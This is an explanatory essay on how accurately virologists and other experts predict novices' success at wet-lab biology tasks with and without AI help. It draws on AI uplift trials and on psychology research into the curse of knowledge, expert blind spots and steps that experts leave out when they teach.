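# How well experts judge the difficulty of biological tasks for novices

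## What experts are asked to estimate

Governments and AI companies want to know whether AI systems make it easier for people without scientific training to misuse biology. The answer depends partly on how often an untrained person would succeed at laboratory work, with and without help. These success rates are hard to observe and have rarely been measured, so experienced scientists often estimate them using their own judgment. But a scientist can be good at a task and still be bad at guessing how a beginner would do at it.

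Active Site, a nonprofit that tests what AI can do in biology, ran a trial with 153 novices. In August 2025, while the trial was under way, it told the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores predictions, about it. The institute then asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts) to predict the result. Researchers call this structured collection of numerical judgments elicitation. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the exercise in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

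The virologists estimate what percentage of people with almost no laboratory experience would complete three basic molecular biology tasks within eight weeks. These novices work alone in a wet lab, a laboratory for physical rather than computer-based biological work, with all the materials they need and very little instruction. Each virologist gives one percentage for novices who have the internet but no AI, and another for novices who have the internet and several leading AI models.

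The expert has probably never watched anyone learn this way. The beginners she knows are students who had a supervisor, a protocol that someone else had already got working, and a colleague at the next bench. To answer, she has to imagine how those students would have done without that help but with a chatbot.

### Why anyone asks

The alternative is to observe novices attempting the task. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call an experiment a "human uplift study" if it measures how access to AI changes people's performance at a task, usually by giving AI to a random half of them. Such experiments are slow. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that helped with the 2025 trial, the trial cost $1.9 million and took the full attention of four people for more than a year. AI companies launched four new frontier models while it was running.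 METR considers money a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run such a trial, since some question-and-answer tests in biology cost as much. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) had only ten volunteers in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, but they warn that even studies of this type can take months to plan and run.

Researchers also can't simply repeat a trial whenever a new model comes out, because each trial needs new participants, as one researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out. A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, can be run on many models in an afternoon, but it leaves out the physical work. Epoch AI, a research group, argued in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that answering the sceptics would probably require studies in which people do hands-on work. AI developers seem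 to partly accept this. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, announced in *Latest from the FMF* that it was paying for a large wet-lab study together with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics.

Regulators and AI companies, however, make decisions without waiting for trials. The EU's AI Act mandates evaluations of the most capable models, and several companies have promised to tie their releases to risk thresholds. They therefore rely on expert judgment, sometimes in places where a reader might mistake it for measurement. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) at Amazon had non-experts write hypothetical misuse plans, some with a model's help and some without. Specialists then graded the plans using a rubric, a written list of scoring criteria, and their grades included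 a likelihood of success for each stage, from 0 to 100 percent. Nobody carried out the plans, so those percentages are opinions about what a non-expert could do. Amazon used the findings in its decisions about safeguards and deployment. Surveys are even further removed from observation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, respondents estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic if AI enabled 10 percent, or 50 percent, of non-experts to do a demanding piece of virology.

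Organisers of a trial also need such guesses before they start. For the Active Site trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had to decide how many people to recruit. That number depends on how many are likely to succeed, and they assumed 18.8 percent would without AI and 40.4 percent with it. If the true rates are much lower, the trial has too few successes to compare and loses much of its power to detect a difference. Organisers must also guess how hard a task will be when they choose it. Romero-Severson and colleagues wanted a task that few people could finish without AI. Their volunteers mostly managed it anyway, although staff helped those who got stuck. The researchers concluded that finding a task both realistic and hard enough would take an immense investment in test runs.

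### The vocabulary

A **novice** is a person with little or no hands-on laboratory experience, but studies define the limit differently. Hong and colleagues admitted people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and half of their participants came from biological fields. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. For their biology plans, Gupta and colleagues required participants to have taken at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology, but excluded anyone who had finished a degree in the field. A second-year biology student and a physicist who has never worked in a wet lab could therefore both count as novices, and an expert who pictures the wrong one can give a wrong estimate even without being biased.

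The **baseline success rate** is the share of novices who complete a task with ordinary resources such as the internet, without AI. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools on both the devices and the network to create an internet-only group. An expert who estimates the baseline therefore has to imagine an internet without AI, which is no longer the internet most people use.

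**Uplift** is the change in success that access to AI causes. Writers on the subject state it either as a difference or as a ratio. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 5 percent of novices succeed without AI and 25 percent with it, which is an uplift of 20 percentage points, or fivefold. METR's example of a larger effect is 15 percentage points, while Active Site, in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives its estimate as a multiple of the baseline.

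The choice matters because a mistake about the baseline also affects the ratio. Suppose 20 percent of novices succeed alone and 40 percent succeed with AI, so AI doubles their chances. An expert who estimates 60 and 80 percent gets the 20-point difference right but thinks AI improves a novice's chances by only a third. Uplift can also be zero or negative, which is why Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer.

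**Tacit knowledge** is know-how that people use but do not, or cannot easily, put into words. A baker, for example, can tell by touch when dough has been kneaded enough. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) divide tacit knowledge into judgment that somebody could write down but hasn't, muscle memory, and knowledge spread across the members of a group. Tacit knowledge complicates estimates of difficulty because novices cannot look it up, and experts, who no longer notice using it, may not count it among the difficulties.

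**Calibration** is how close the average estimate is to the actual average success rate. **Resolution** is how well the estimates separate the tasks novices find hard from those they find easy. The invented figures below show the percentage of first-time bakers who produce an acceptable result from a recipe, and two professional bakers' guesses of that percentage.

| Bread | Actual success (%) | Anna's estimate (%) | Ben's estimate (%) |
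|---|---|---|---|
| Flatbread | 80 | 95 | 40 |
| Tin loaf | 50 | 80 | 45 |
| Sourdough | 20 | 60 | 35 |
| Baguette | 10 | 45 | 40 |
| Average | 40 | 70 | 40 |

Anna has good resolution and bad calibration. She ranks the four breads correctly, with wide gaps between them, but her estimates average 30 points too high. Ben is perfectly calibrated but has almost no idea which bread is hard.

Ben's estimates are more useful for predicting how many beginners will succeed across the whole range, while Anna's are more useful for deciding which bread needs a class. Subtracting 30 points from each of Anna's estimates brings them all within 15 points of the truth. Ben's can't be corrected this way because they contain hardly any information about the individual breads. But nobody knows to subtract 30 from Anna's until some beginners have baked some bread, which is one reason why even a few trials are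 worth having. A single estimate about a single task gives no information about resolution, however far off it is.

### Too hopeful or too doubtful

An **expert blind spot** is a systematic error in an expert's estimate of how hard something is for a novice. The expert can overestimate or underestimate the difficulty.

Experts may overestimate how often novices will succeed. Psychologists use the phrase **curse of knowledge** for the tendency of people who know something to misjudge what those who don't know it can think or do. Skills that took years to learn become automatic, and experts forget that they once learned them as separate steps. The error compounds when a task has several stages. Active Site notes that the probability of completing all three of its core tasks is the product of the probabilities for each. If an expert gives novices who reach each of three stages a 60 percent chance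 of completing it, but the true figure is 40 percent, the expert will expect about 22 percent to finish when only about 6 percent do. The expert's estimate is 1.5 times the true figure for each stage, but more than three times the true figure for the whole task.

An expert may instead overestimate how often novices will fail, by assuming that a long training was necessary. A doctorate takes years, but few people spend those years on one procedure, and a beginner who wants to do one thing can skip most of the curriculum. Jia and colleagues argue that discussions of biological risk make this mistake. They rank laboratory skills by how long people take to learn them, from manual techniques (days with supervision, weeks without) to diagnosing failures that nobody has documented (years). They say that grouping these skills together as "tacit knowledge" creates a single barrier that looks higher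 than it is. As evidence, they cite the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, a contest in engineering biological systems.

That evidence is weaker than it looks as a guide to the baseline success rate. It counts people who are doing the work, generally as part of a team, but a success rate also requires the number who tried and gave up. The argument also comes from people with about sixty years of combined laboratory experience. When people like that report that the basics are easy, they may be correcting other experts' excessive respect for training, or they may have forgotten what the basics were like, and either would feel the same to them.

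The direction of the error is therefore an empirical question, and it may differ between tasks. Hong and colleagues found both errors in one trial. The procedures as a whole were considerably harder for novices than expected from expert consultation and pilot runs. Keeping cells alive in culture was easier than expected, though people had thought it would be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. Errors like these partly cancel in an average, so an expert who is too optimistic about one task and too pessimistic about the next can appear well calibrated, much as Ben does.

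### The task, the AI and the user

For her first percentage, for people with the internet alone, the virologist only has to judge how hard the task is for a novice. For her second, she also has to judge whether the AI gives correct and complete answers to a well-put question, and how well a novice can use it. These two additional judgments are easy to confuse. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) distinguishes them by listing one kind of evaluation in which specialists assess whether an AI system can perform professional tasks, and another that measures whether the system improves what its users can do.

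An AI system can do very well in the first kind of evaluation while making little difference in the second. METR notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was beating 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But experts write the questions in such tests, and they use technical language and know which details matter. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. In the 2025 trial, 40 percent of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. People's skill with AI also changes while the model stays the same. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift for a person who had never used generative AI, but possibly a good deal for the same person six months later.

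Even after a trial is finished, it takes some work to tell which of the three was responsible for a result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI for one of the tasks. Participants first had to choose the right materials and method on paper, then carry out the work at the bench. Only 29 participants with AI went to the bench with a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded. The original coding had 56 choosing the right materials, but many of them had requested several wrong ones as well and then used the wrong ones. If all 56 are counted, roughly four in five failed at the bench, which makes lack of hands-on skill look like the obstacle.

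Some failures that had looked like poor bench skills were therefore due to bad advice. How many is uncertain, because the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. The bad advice was partly due to poorly written prompts, which Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from mid-2025 handled much worse than 2026 models do. As models get better at guessing what a confused user needs, the user's own skill should matter less, so estimates of how much it matters will have to be revised as models improve.

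Suppose the virologist had answered 10 percent without AI and 30 percent with it, and the trial had found 10 percent in both groups. She would have been right about how hard the task is without AI but would have overestimated how much AI helps. Her two numbers would be the same whether she had overrated the AI's advice or beginners' ability to get good advice from it and follow it. If she had overrated the advice, she should revise her estimate when a more accurate model appears, but if she had overrated the beginners, she should revise it as people get more practice with AI, even without a new model.

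## Psychology experiments on predicting what novices know and can do

The virologist's estimate for novices without AI is a kind of judgment that psychologists have studied since the 1970s, usually with simpler material such as old wars, tapped tunes, trivia questions and mobile phones. Simpler material has a big advantage because experimenters can measure what uninformed people really know or do and score the guess against it.

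### From hindsight to the curse of knowledge

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of an obscure historical event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how probable each of four outcomes had been. He told some readers nothing about the ending and told others that one of the outcomes had happened, whether or not it really had. Readers who weren't told the ending gave a British victory a probability of about 34 percent on average, while those told the British had won gave it about 57 percent. In follow-up experiments, Fischhoff asked people who knew an outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it, or as strangers without that knowledge had answered. They overestimated how well they would have predicted the outcome, and how well the strangers had.

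People also misremember how uncertain they were. Conversable Economist's *The Curse of Knowledge* (2021) describes an experiment in which Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow, and later asked them to recall their predictions. When people believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it higher odds than they actually had. This casts doubt on the obvious advice to estimate a beginner's chances by thinking back to being one.

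The phrase "curse of knowledge" comes from economics. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, credit Robin Hogarth with suggesting it. Economists had usually assumed that a well-informed person can work out what a less-informed person believes. If a seller knows everything the buyer knows and also knows about a hidden defect, she should be able to set the defect aside when guessing what the buyer would pay. Camerer and colleagues proposed that people only manage this partly, and wrote the failure as a weighted average:

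guess about the uninformed person's belief = w × (own informed belief) + (1 − w) × (the uninformed person's actual belief)

w is 0 if the informed person completely ignores her extra information, and 1 if she assumes everyone knows what she knows. Suppose uninformed people expect a company to earn $3.00 a share, and the true figure is $4.00. If someone who has seen the true figure guesses that the others expected $3.40, her guess is 40% of the way from their estimate to the true figure, so w is 0.4.

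Researchers measured how much knowing an outcome biases people's guesses about what others predicted without knowing it. They had 51 business students read investment reports on eight little-known companies and forecast each company's 1980 earnings. Other students saw the same reports with the real earnings filled in, and were paid for close guesses of the first group's average forecast. On average, their guesses leaned towards the real earnings. A further 31 students did the same guessing task without seeing the real earnings, and their guesses scattered around the first group's average with no consistent lean. This indicates that the students understood their peers well enough, but knowing the earnings biased their guesses.

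Telling some of the informed students the correct answer after each guess did not change the bias. Trading reduced the bias. When two groups of nine students bought and sold assets whose value depended on the first group's forecasts, the bias in their judgments was about half as large as among students who worked alone.

The failure of feedback may be less relevant to laboratory estimates than it seems. The companies' real earnings were sometimes above the uninformed forecast and sometimes below it, so the bias raised some guesses and lowered others. A student who noticed that her last guess was too high could not assume that the next one would be too. An expert who is consistently too optimistic about novices has a simpler pattern to learn from, if someone tells her the results.

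The best-known demonstration is Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral research at Stanford, which The Decision Lab's *Curse of Knowledge* summarises. Newton had people tap the rhythms of well-known songs on a table while listeners tried to name them. Tappers expected listeners to recognise about 50 percent of the songs, but listeners named 3 of 120, or 2.5 percent.

The twentyfold error in Newton's experiment, which writers on communication often repeat, depends on the task. The tapper hears the whole melody in her head while the listener hears only knocks with no pitch, so the gap between what the two people know is unusually large. The experiment also required no expertise in the ordinary sense, since knowing the name of the song was enough. It shows that a piece of knowledge can quickly distort a prediction about someone who lacks it, but it gives no reason to think that a virologist's estimates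 are wrong by a similar factor.

### Predicting how long beginners take

Pamela Hinds studied predictions of skill in *The Curse of Expertise* (1999). She asked experts, people with intermediate experience and novices to predict how long novices would need to complete a complex task, then compared their predictions with the actual times. The task involved mobile phones, which were still new to many people, and included saving and erasing voicemail messages, according to OpenSesame, a company that sells online courses. The experts' predictions were too low and less accurate than those of people with less experience.

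Retellings of the study disagree about whether experts guessed too high or too low. Conversable Economist reports that experienced salespeople guessed about twice the time that novices needed. OpenSesame correctly reports that the experts guessed too low; Hinds describes her attempts at correction as attempts to reduce underestimation. The reversed version would make one of the few experiments on skill appear to support the view that experts exaggerate difficulty.

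Some difference other than expertise could explain why the experts predicted less well than other people. For example, people who go into phone sales may be impatient. In a second study, Hinds therefore created the differences in expertise herself, and the people with more expertise again predicted novices' times less well.

Hinds also tried to correct the experts by having them remember their own early attempts or by giving them a list of problems that beginners commonly run into. Neither method helped. OpenSesame adds that when Hinds asked experts to break the task into steps, they listed as many steps as beginners did. They had the procedure right but misjudged how hard each part would be to learn. Experts in other fields do leave out steps when they describe what they do, but an expert who lists every step can evidently still be far too optimistic.

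OpenSesame concludes that the more expert someone is, the more she will underestimate how hard a task is for novices. Hinds differs slightly, suggesting that people with intermediate expertise may predict best. PBS's *The Science of Smart* similarly advises beginners to look for a teacher only slightly ahead of them. People have to do a task to learn where its difficulties are, but after years of practice they no longer notice them. A student who recently learned the techniques might therefore be a better choice for the survey than either a virologist or a member of the public. Nobody has shown that this holds for laboratory work, but any trial that already has forecasters could test it at little cost.

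### Three rounds of trivia

Hinds compared people at different levels of expertise. In *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, Tullis and Feder (2022) instead followed the same people as they learned, and checked both how they ranked items by difficulty and their average prediction. Theirs is therefore the most informative of these experiments about which parts of an expert's judgment to trust.

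In the first of four experiments, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions. After answering each question, they saw the correct answer and then estimated what percentage of other students would know it without having studied it. They went through the set three times. A separate group of 100 students had already answered the questions with no help, so Tullis and Feder knew the true percentages, which ranged from 2 to 89 and averaged 44.

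| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the estimator answered correctly (%) | 43 | 81 | 88 |
| Average estimate for others (%) | 53 | 55 | 57 |
| Overestimate (percentage points) | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Resolution (correlation with true difficulty) | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Both kinds of accuracy got worse as the students learned the answers. They credited other people with more knowledge and became slightly less able to tell the hard questions from the easy ones. Resolution here is the correlation between a student's estimates and the true percentages, where 1 means that they rose and fell exactly in line and 0 means that they were unrelated.

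Nine of the twelve points of overestimation were already present in round one, when the students had seen each answer just once, a moment before estimating. Later practice added the other three. Consistent with this, the fourth experiment had 352 students study some answers up to three times and never see others, and their estimates were much more inflated for the answers studied three times than for those never seen. Finding out the answer seems to cause most of the overestimation, and rehearsing it adds some more. If skills work the same way, a scientist with two years' experience could be nearly as biased as one with twenty, but Hinds's result for intermediate users suggests that skills may work differently.

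Some of the overestimate may have nothing to do with knowledge. People who are unsure tend to give answers near the middle of a scale, and Tullis and Feder mention this as a possible starting point for their students' estimates. A pull towards 50 percent hardly matters when the true average is 44 percent, but it would matter a great deal if the true average were 5 percent. Forecasters who know little about novices could then appear to show the curse of knowledge when they are only being cautious.

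To find out why accuracy fell, Tullis and Feder used a method called the lens model. People can't see directly what a stranger knows, so they judge it through clues, as if through a lens. The students had two good clues from their own experience: whether they could answer the question and how long it took them. If a student hesitated for fifteen seconds and then got a question wrong, it is probably hard for other students too.

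Tullis and Feder measure two properties of these clues. Validity is how well the clues predict the true difficulty of the questions, and utilization is how strongly the student's estimates follow them. Both are calculated with a regression, which measures how closely one set of numbers tracks another. For example, a baker's memory of which loaves went wrong when she was learning is a valid clue about what beginners will struggle with, but her utilization is low if she ignores it when planning a class.

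With practice, the students' own experience became a worse guide to how hard a question was. By round three they were answering almost everything correctly in about four seconds, down from nearly eleven, so easy and hard questions felt much the same. Their estimates also followed their own speed and accuracy less closely. They had relied on these clues somewhat too much at the start, but their reliance then fell further than the clues' value did. The students seem to have noticed that their own performance was no longer informative, but they had nothing better to use instead, and their estimates became noisier.

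### Projection or lost cues

There are two broad explanations for why experts misjudge what novices find hard. On the projection account, an expert starts from what she knows herself and doesn't adjust far enough for the fact that others don't know it. On the lost-cue account, she may adjust far enough, but having learned the task, she no longer has the mistakes and hesitations from which she could once tell what was hard. Of the bakers in the previous section, projection would produce estimates like Anna's, which are too high but in the right order. Losing the cues would make an expert more like Ben, who can't tell whether a baguette or a flatbread is harder to make.

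The evidence for projection is strongest where people's errors lean towards what they themselves know. Camerer and colleagues found that guesses leaned towards the private information whether it was higher or lower, and it is hard to see how a lack of clues alone would cause that. Fischhoff's readers likewise shifted towards whichever outcome they had heard. Tullis and Feder accept that they can't tell from their experiments what causes the average overestimate. Their argument for lost cues concerns resolution, which is how well people distinguish harder items from easier ones.

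The main argument comes from the fourth experiment. Half of the students answered each question just before estimating how many others would know it, which drew their attention to their own knowledge. The other half made all their estimates first. If projecting their own knowledge onto others made students rank the questions less accurately, the second group should have ranked them better. The second group did rely less on their own experience (a weight of 0.48 against 0.55), but they ranked the questions almost exactly as well as the first group (a resolution of 0.47 against 0.48).

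This is decent evidence, but it doesn't rule out projection. In both groups the clues should have had a weight of only about 0.35, so even the students who relied on themselves less still did so too much. The experiment tested a small reduction in projection, and a larger one might have helped.

The second experiment is harder to reconcile with the lost-cue account. Tullis and Feder showed students the correct answers to only half of the questions. On the other half, students learned nothing over the three rounds, so their own experience stayed as informative as before. Yet resolution fell for both halves. Taken at face value, this means that repeating the exercise makes people's rankings worse even when they learn nothing. But the falls were so small that a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit a change and no change, found no real support for either. The claim that learning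 harms resolution therefore rests mostly on the first experiment, which can't separate the effect of learning from that of repetition because everyone saw all the answers.

In the same experiment, however, students ranked the questions by difficulty more accurately when they had seen the answers. An answer is a clue to how hard its question is, since more people will probably get it if it is a city everyone has heard of. This suggests that knowledge can make someone's average estimate less accurate while improving their ranking. A panel of virologists might therefore be good judges of which of three tasks novices would find hardest, even if they are poor judges of what share of novices would succeed.

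Neither account fully explains the results of Hinds's attempts to correct experts' predictions. If experts have forgotten what was hard, asking them to remember shouldn't help, and it didn't. But a list of beginners' common problems should have replaced some of the missing cues, and that didn't help either. Perhaps the list described what goes wrong but not how often, or how much time each problem takes up, so an expert who read that beginners get lost in the menus could still imagine them getting lost for only ten seconds.

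The two explanations call for different remedies. Subtracting a measured error corrected Anna's estimates and would do the same for an expert who projects their own experience onto novices, but an expert who has lost the cues to difficulty would need to watch some novices. Warnings alone do little in either case. Tullis and Feder cite earlier studies in which people warned about the bias showed just as much of it.

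### Teachers who misjudge what is hard

Teachers should be the best placed of all experts to avoid these errors, since they see novices fail every week. In *An Investigation of Teachers' Beliefs of Students' Algebra Development* (2000), Mitchell Nathan and Kenneth Koedinger asked 105 mathematics teachers, from elementary to high school, to rank types of problems by how hard students would find them. Some problems were equations, such as 2x + 5 = 19. Others put the same arithmetic into a story, such as finding the length of a 19-dollar taxi ride when the taxi charges five dollars plus two dollars a mile.

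Teachers tended to expect the equation to be easier, because they thought students must learn to handle the symbols before applying them to stories. But in Koedinger and Nathan's research, high-school students solved about two thirds of the story problems and fewer than half of the equations. Many worked out the taxi problem without writing an equation. They subtracted 5 from 19 and halved the result, or tried numbers until one worked.

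High-school teachers, who had the most training in mathematics, made the poorest predictions, and middle-school teachers made the best. Nathan and Koedinger called this an expert blind spot. People fluent in algebra see an equation as the story problem with the distracting words removed, but beginners are still learning to read the notation.

Fluency may not fully explain the error. Nathan and Koedinger point out that textbooks also present symbolic problems before story problems, so teachers might have inferred the order of difficulty from the order of the chapters. The error would then come from a belief about learning that the profession shares, rather than from a failure to imagine how beginners think. It would also be easier to correct, because people can give up a belief when they see data that contradict it.

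The teachers overestimated how well students would do on equations and underestimated how well they would do on story problems. They assumed students would solve a story problem the proper way, by translating it into symbols and then solving the equation, which would have been more work. An expert who considers only the method taught to trained people will underestimate those who get the same result another way. Jia and colleagues are partly making this point when they complain that biologists overrate the need for long training.

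Evidence from workplaces is more limited but supports the same conclusion. *Expert to novice and back again* (Vinson, 2013) quotes a study of a power-generation firm whose in-house experts taught classes for new staff. The experts usually tried to adapt their material for beginners but still misjudged what beginners needed to learn. The study compared the experts' perceptions with feedback from the people in the classes, who may not have known what they needed either.

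Some experts who specialise in how students learn physics do better. They have judged the difficulty of introductory mechanics problems fairly accurately when compared with exam results, although their own knowledge seemed to mislead them on certain types of question. Their field consists largely of collecting students' mistakes, and long experience in a subject such as physics or virology doesn't by itself teach experts which mistakes novices make.

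### Learners who expect to stay bad

In the studies above, the people making the predictions already knew the answer or had mastered the skill. Beginners make the opposite mistake about themselves. *Underpredicting Learning after Initial Experience with a Product* (Billeter, Kalra and Loewenstein, 2011) reports six experiments on products that take skill to use, a category that includes computers and sports equipment. After a first try, people underpredicted how quickly they would improve.

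Billeter and colleagues trace this to skills becoming automatic sooner than people expect. At first, a new skill demands slow, deliberate attention to every movement, but with practice much of it no longer does. Someone who has just spent ten minutes hunting for letters on an unfamiliar keyboard imagines hunting slightly faster next week, rather than typing while she thinks about something else.

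In a doctoral dissertation on the same subject, Billeter (2008) named this pessimism the all-thumbs effect. She told learners about it before letting them revise their predictions, but they ignored the information. The pessimism leads people to give up on products that would have benefited them, according to BYU News' summary of the research, *Consumers underpredict their ability to learn new products*.

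The all-thumbs effect runs in the opposite direction to the curse of knowledge, but in both cases people seem to treat their present condition as normal. Experts can't recall a skill being hard once it has become automatic, and beginners who find it laborious can't foresee it getting easier. This gives some support to the idea that projection is a general habit, since learners on their first day have lost no cues and instead read too much into the many fresh ones they have.

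The experiments tested people's predictions of their own progress, so they are only indirect evidence about experts. An expert might make the same mistake when watching someone else's first attempt. A scientist whose idea of a novice comes from one afternoon with a clumsy visitor has seen the worst point on the learning curve, and may assume that eight weeks of practice would go the same way. If recent beginners judged difficulty instead of experts, those with a few months' practice may well remember the difficulties best, but those on their second day would be likely to overstate them.

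### From a trivia question to eight weeks at the bench

The tendency to overestimate what novices know probably carries over to laboratory work when success depends on knowledge. A scientist who can see at a glance that a culture is unhealthy is much like a student who has just read the answer to a trivia question. She will probably overestimate how many novices would see it too, and warning her or rewarding her for accuracy is unlikely to prevent this.

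The sizes of the errors in these experiments don't apply to the virologist's predictions, partly because the experiments measured different things. Hinds's experts misjudged how long beginners take, whereas the virologist has to predict how many will finish by a deadline. Misjudging the time leads to misjudging the success rate only if the deadline is tight. Suppose a pottery class lasts eight weeks, and its teacher believes that beginners learn twice as fast as they do. If half of them need more than ten weeks to make a decent teapot, she will expect half to manage it by week five and most by the end of the class, but fewer than half will. If nearly everyone can make a simple bowl within three weeks, she will expect it to take a week and a half, but she will still correctly predict how many will have made one by the end of the class.

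Real experts also learned what they know much longer ago than the participants in these experiments did. Tullis and Feder's students knew they had learned the answers on the same screen a few minutes earlier, which probably helped them discount what they knew. Tullis and Feder expect the bias to be stronger in people who have forgotten learning something. A scientist who learned to use a pipette at nineteen may not think of that skill as knowledge.

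On the other hand, laboratory scientists still have experiments fail after decades of experience, whereas trivia experts stop making mistakes. If people learn what is hard from their own errors and hesitations, scientists still get some of those cues, at least for the parts of the work that remain difficult for everybody. The lost-cue account would then predict that scientists misjudge difficulty most for the basic skills that no longer give them trouble, and least for procedures that are notoriously unreliable.

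Tullis and Feder's students also had the advantage of estimating what other students from the same courses knew. A virologist has to imagine people with a different education and forecast weeks of learning. In the trivia and phone experiments, novices had no time to practise, make mistakes and try again. Over eight weeks, improvement could matter more than the starting point, and Billeter and colleagues found that people underrated improvement.

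Success also depends on persistence, which none of these experts had to predict. After a failed experiment, a novice working alone in a laboratory has to decide whether to start again. If she misjudges her prospects as badly as Billeter's learners did, she may give up just before the work would have become easier. An expert could therefore judge every technical difficulty correctly and still misjudge how many novices will keep trying after a failure.

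## Studies of what experts leave out, and the dispute over tacit knowledge

To judge how hard each part of a task is for a novice, an expert first has to notice all the parts. Hinds's experts did so for a mobile phone task, listing as many steps as beginners did. Surgical procedures are longer and take years to learn, and researchers who counted what surgeons left out when explaining them found that they missed a great deal.

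### How practice hides decisions

Someone learning to drive a manual car has to think through her first hill start one action at a time. She presses the clutch, selects first gear, adds some throttle, lets the clutch up until the car begins to strain, and releases the handbrake. Between actions, she has to remember what comes next and make decisions, such as whether the engine sounds as the instructor said it should. This takes so much attention that she can't hold a conversation.

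With practice, finishing one action prompts the next, and she no longer has to recall the order. Later the actions overlap, until the hill start feels like a single act. She used to listen to the engine, compare the sound with the instructor's description and decide whether to lift her foot further. Now she responds to the sound without thinking. Ten years later she tells her son to let the clutch up slowly, and he stalls, because the right speed depends on the engine's sound, which she doesn't realize she is listening for.

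Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, describe this as a change from declarative to procedural knowledge. Declarative knowledge is made up of facts a person can hold in mind and state. Procedural knowledge is knowing how to perform a task, and once it becomes automatic it works quickly and outside awareness. It includes decisions as well as movements, so an expert can stop noticing her own judgments and leave them out of an explanation even when she tries to be complete.

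### Counting the missing steps

Researchers use cognitive task analysis, a set of structured interview methods, to recover what experts leave out. The interviewer goes through a task with an expert, sometimes using a recording of it, and asks what she decided at each point and what would have changed her decision.

Sullivan and colleagues filmed three surgeons as each taught colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, to a junior trainee who was watching. They asked the surgeons to think aloud and to be as thorough as possible. The researchers then used interviews with the same surgeons to list 26 essential steps and the decisions a surgeon has to make, and checked the recordings against these lists. (The paper gives the number of decisions as both 14 and 16.)

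| | Steps mentioned (%) | Steps explained, with how to do them (%) | Decisions described (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61 | 50 | 43 |
| Surgeon B | 46 | 30 | 25 |
| Surgeon C | 50 | 26 | 38 |

All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers, and they knew the researchers were studying them. Even so, each explained how to do at most half of the steps and described fewer than half of the decisions. One of the decisions is how hard a surgeon can push without causing harm, which is much like knowing when to stop lifting the clutch.

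The percentages depend heavily on the list of steps, and no accepted list existed. Some of the listed steps, such as getting the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works, are hardly hidden knowledge. A surgeon who doesn't mention consent to a trainee doctor probably assumes the trainee knows about it. Sullivan and colleagues tried to allow for this by asking each surgeon for a full description after the procedure, but their percentages come only from the filmed teaching.

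*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a study that addressed part of this problem. Three surgeons taught an emergency procedure for opening a patient's airway, and three others helped the researchers establish a list of 46 items. The surgeons who taught left out, on average, 71 percent of the relevant clinical knowledge, 51 percent of the actions and 73 percent of the decisions. They explained how to perform only 13 percent of the actions.

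The researchers also scored the interviews, in which surgeons describing the procedure covered 44 percent of the list without prompting and 66 percent with it. A surgeon being interviewed isn't managing a class and has no reason to leave out details, so the 44 percent is better evidence of hidden knowledge than the teaching figures. The third still missing after prompting is harder to interpret, because the list combines several surgeons' methods and may include steps that some of them do differently or not at all.

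Experts in other fields probably leave things out too, as surgeons do. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, note that research in a variety of fields has found that experts leave out critical information about their judgments and decisions.

Omissions like these would tend to make experts overestimate a novice's chance of success. Suppose a soufflé takes ten steps, a beginner has a 90 percent chance of getting each one right, and a single mistake ruins it. The beginner's chance of success is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. A chef who judges five of the steps correctly but overlooks the other five would estimate 59 percent, because overlooking a step amounts to assuming that nobody fails at it. The error is smaller when a mistake doesn't ruin the result or the beginner can start again. An expert who gives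 one overall percentage may not think in steps at all, so the omission studies suggest the direction of the error but not its size.

### Teaching from the fuller list

If the missing steps matter, beginners should do better when someone supplies them. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) tested this with the same airway procedure in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*. They interviewed six trauma surgeons separately, combined the answers into one list and asked the surgeons to correct it. They randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to one of two classes. Both classes had a lecture, a demonstration on a model and guided practice with feedback, but in one the slides, the instructor's script and the students' practice sheet came from the list.

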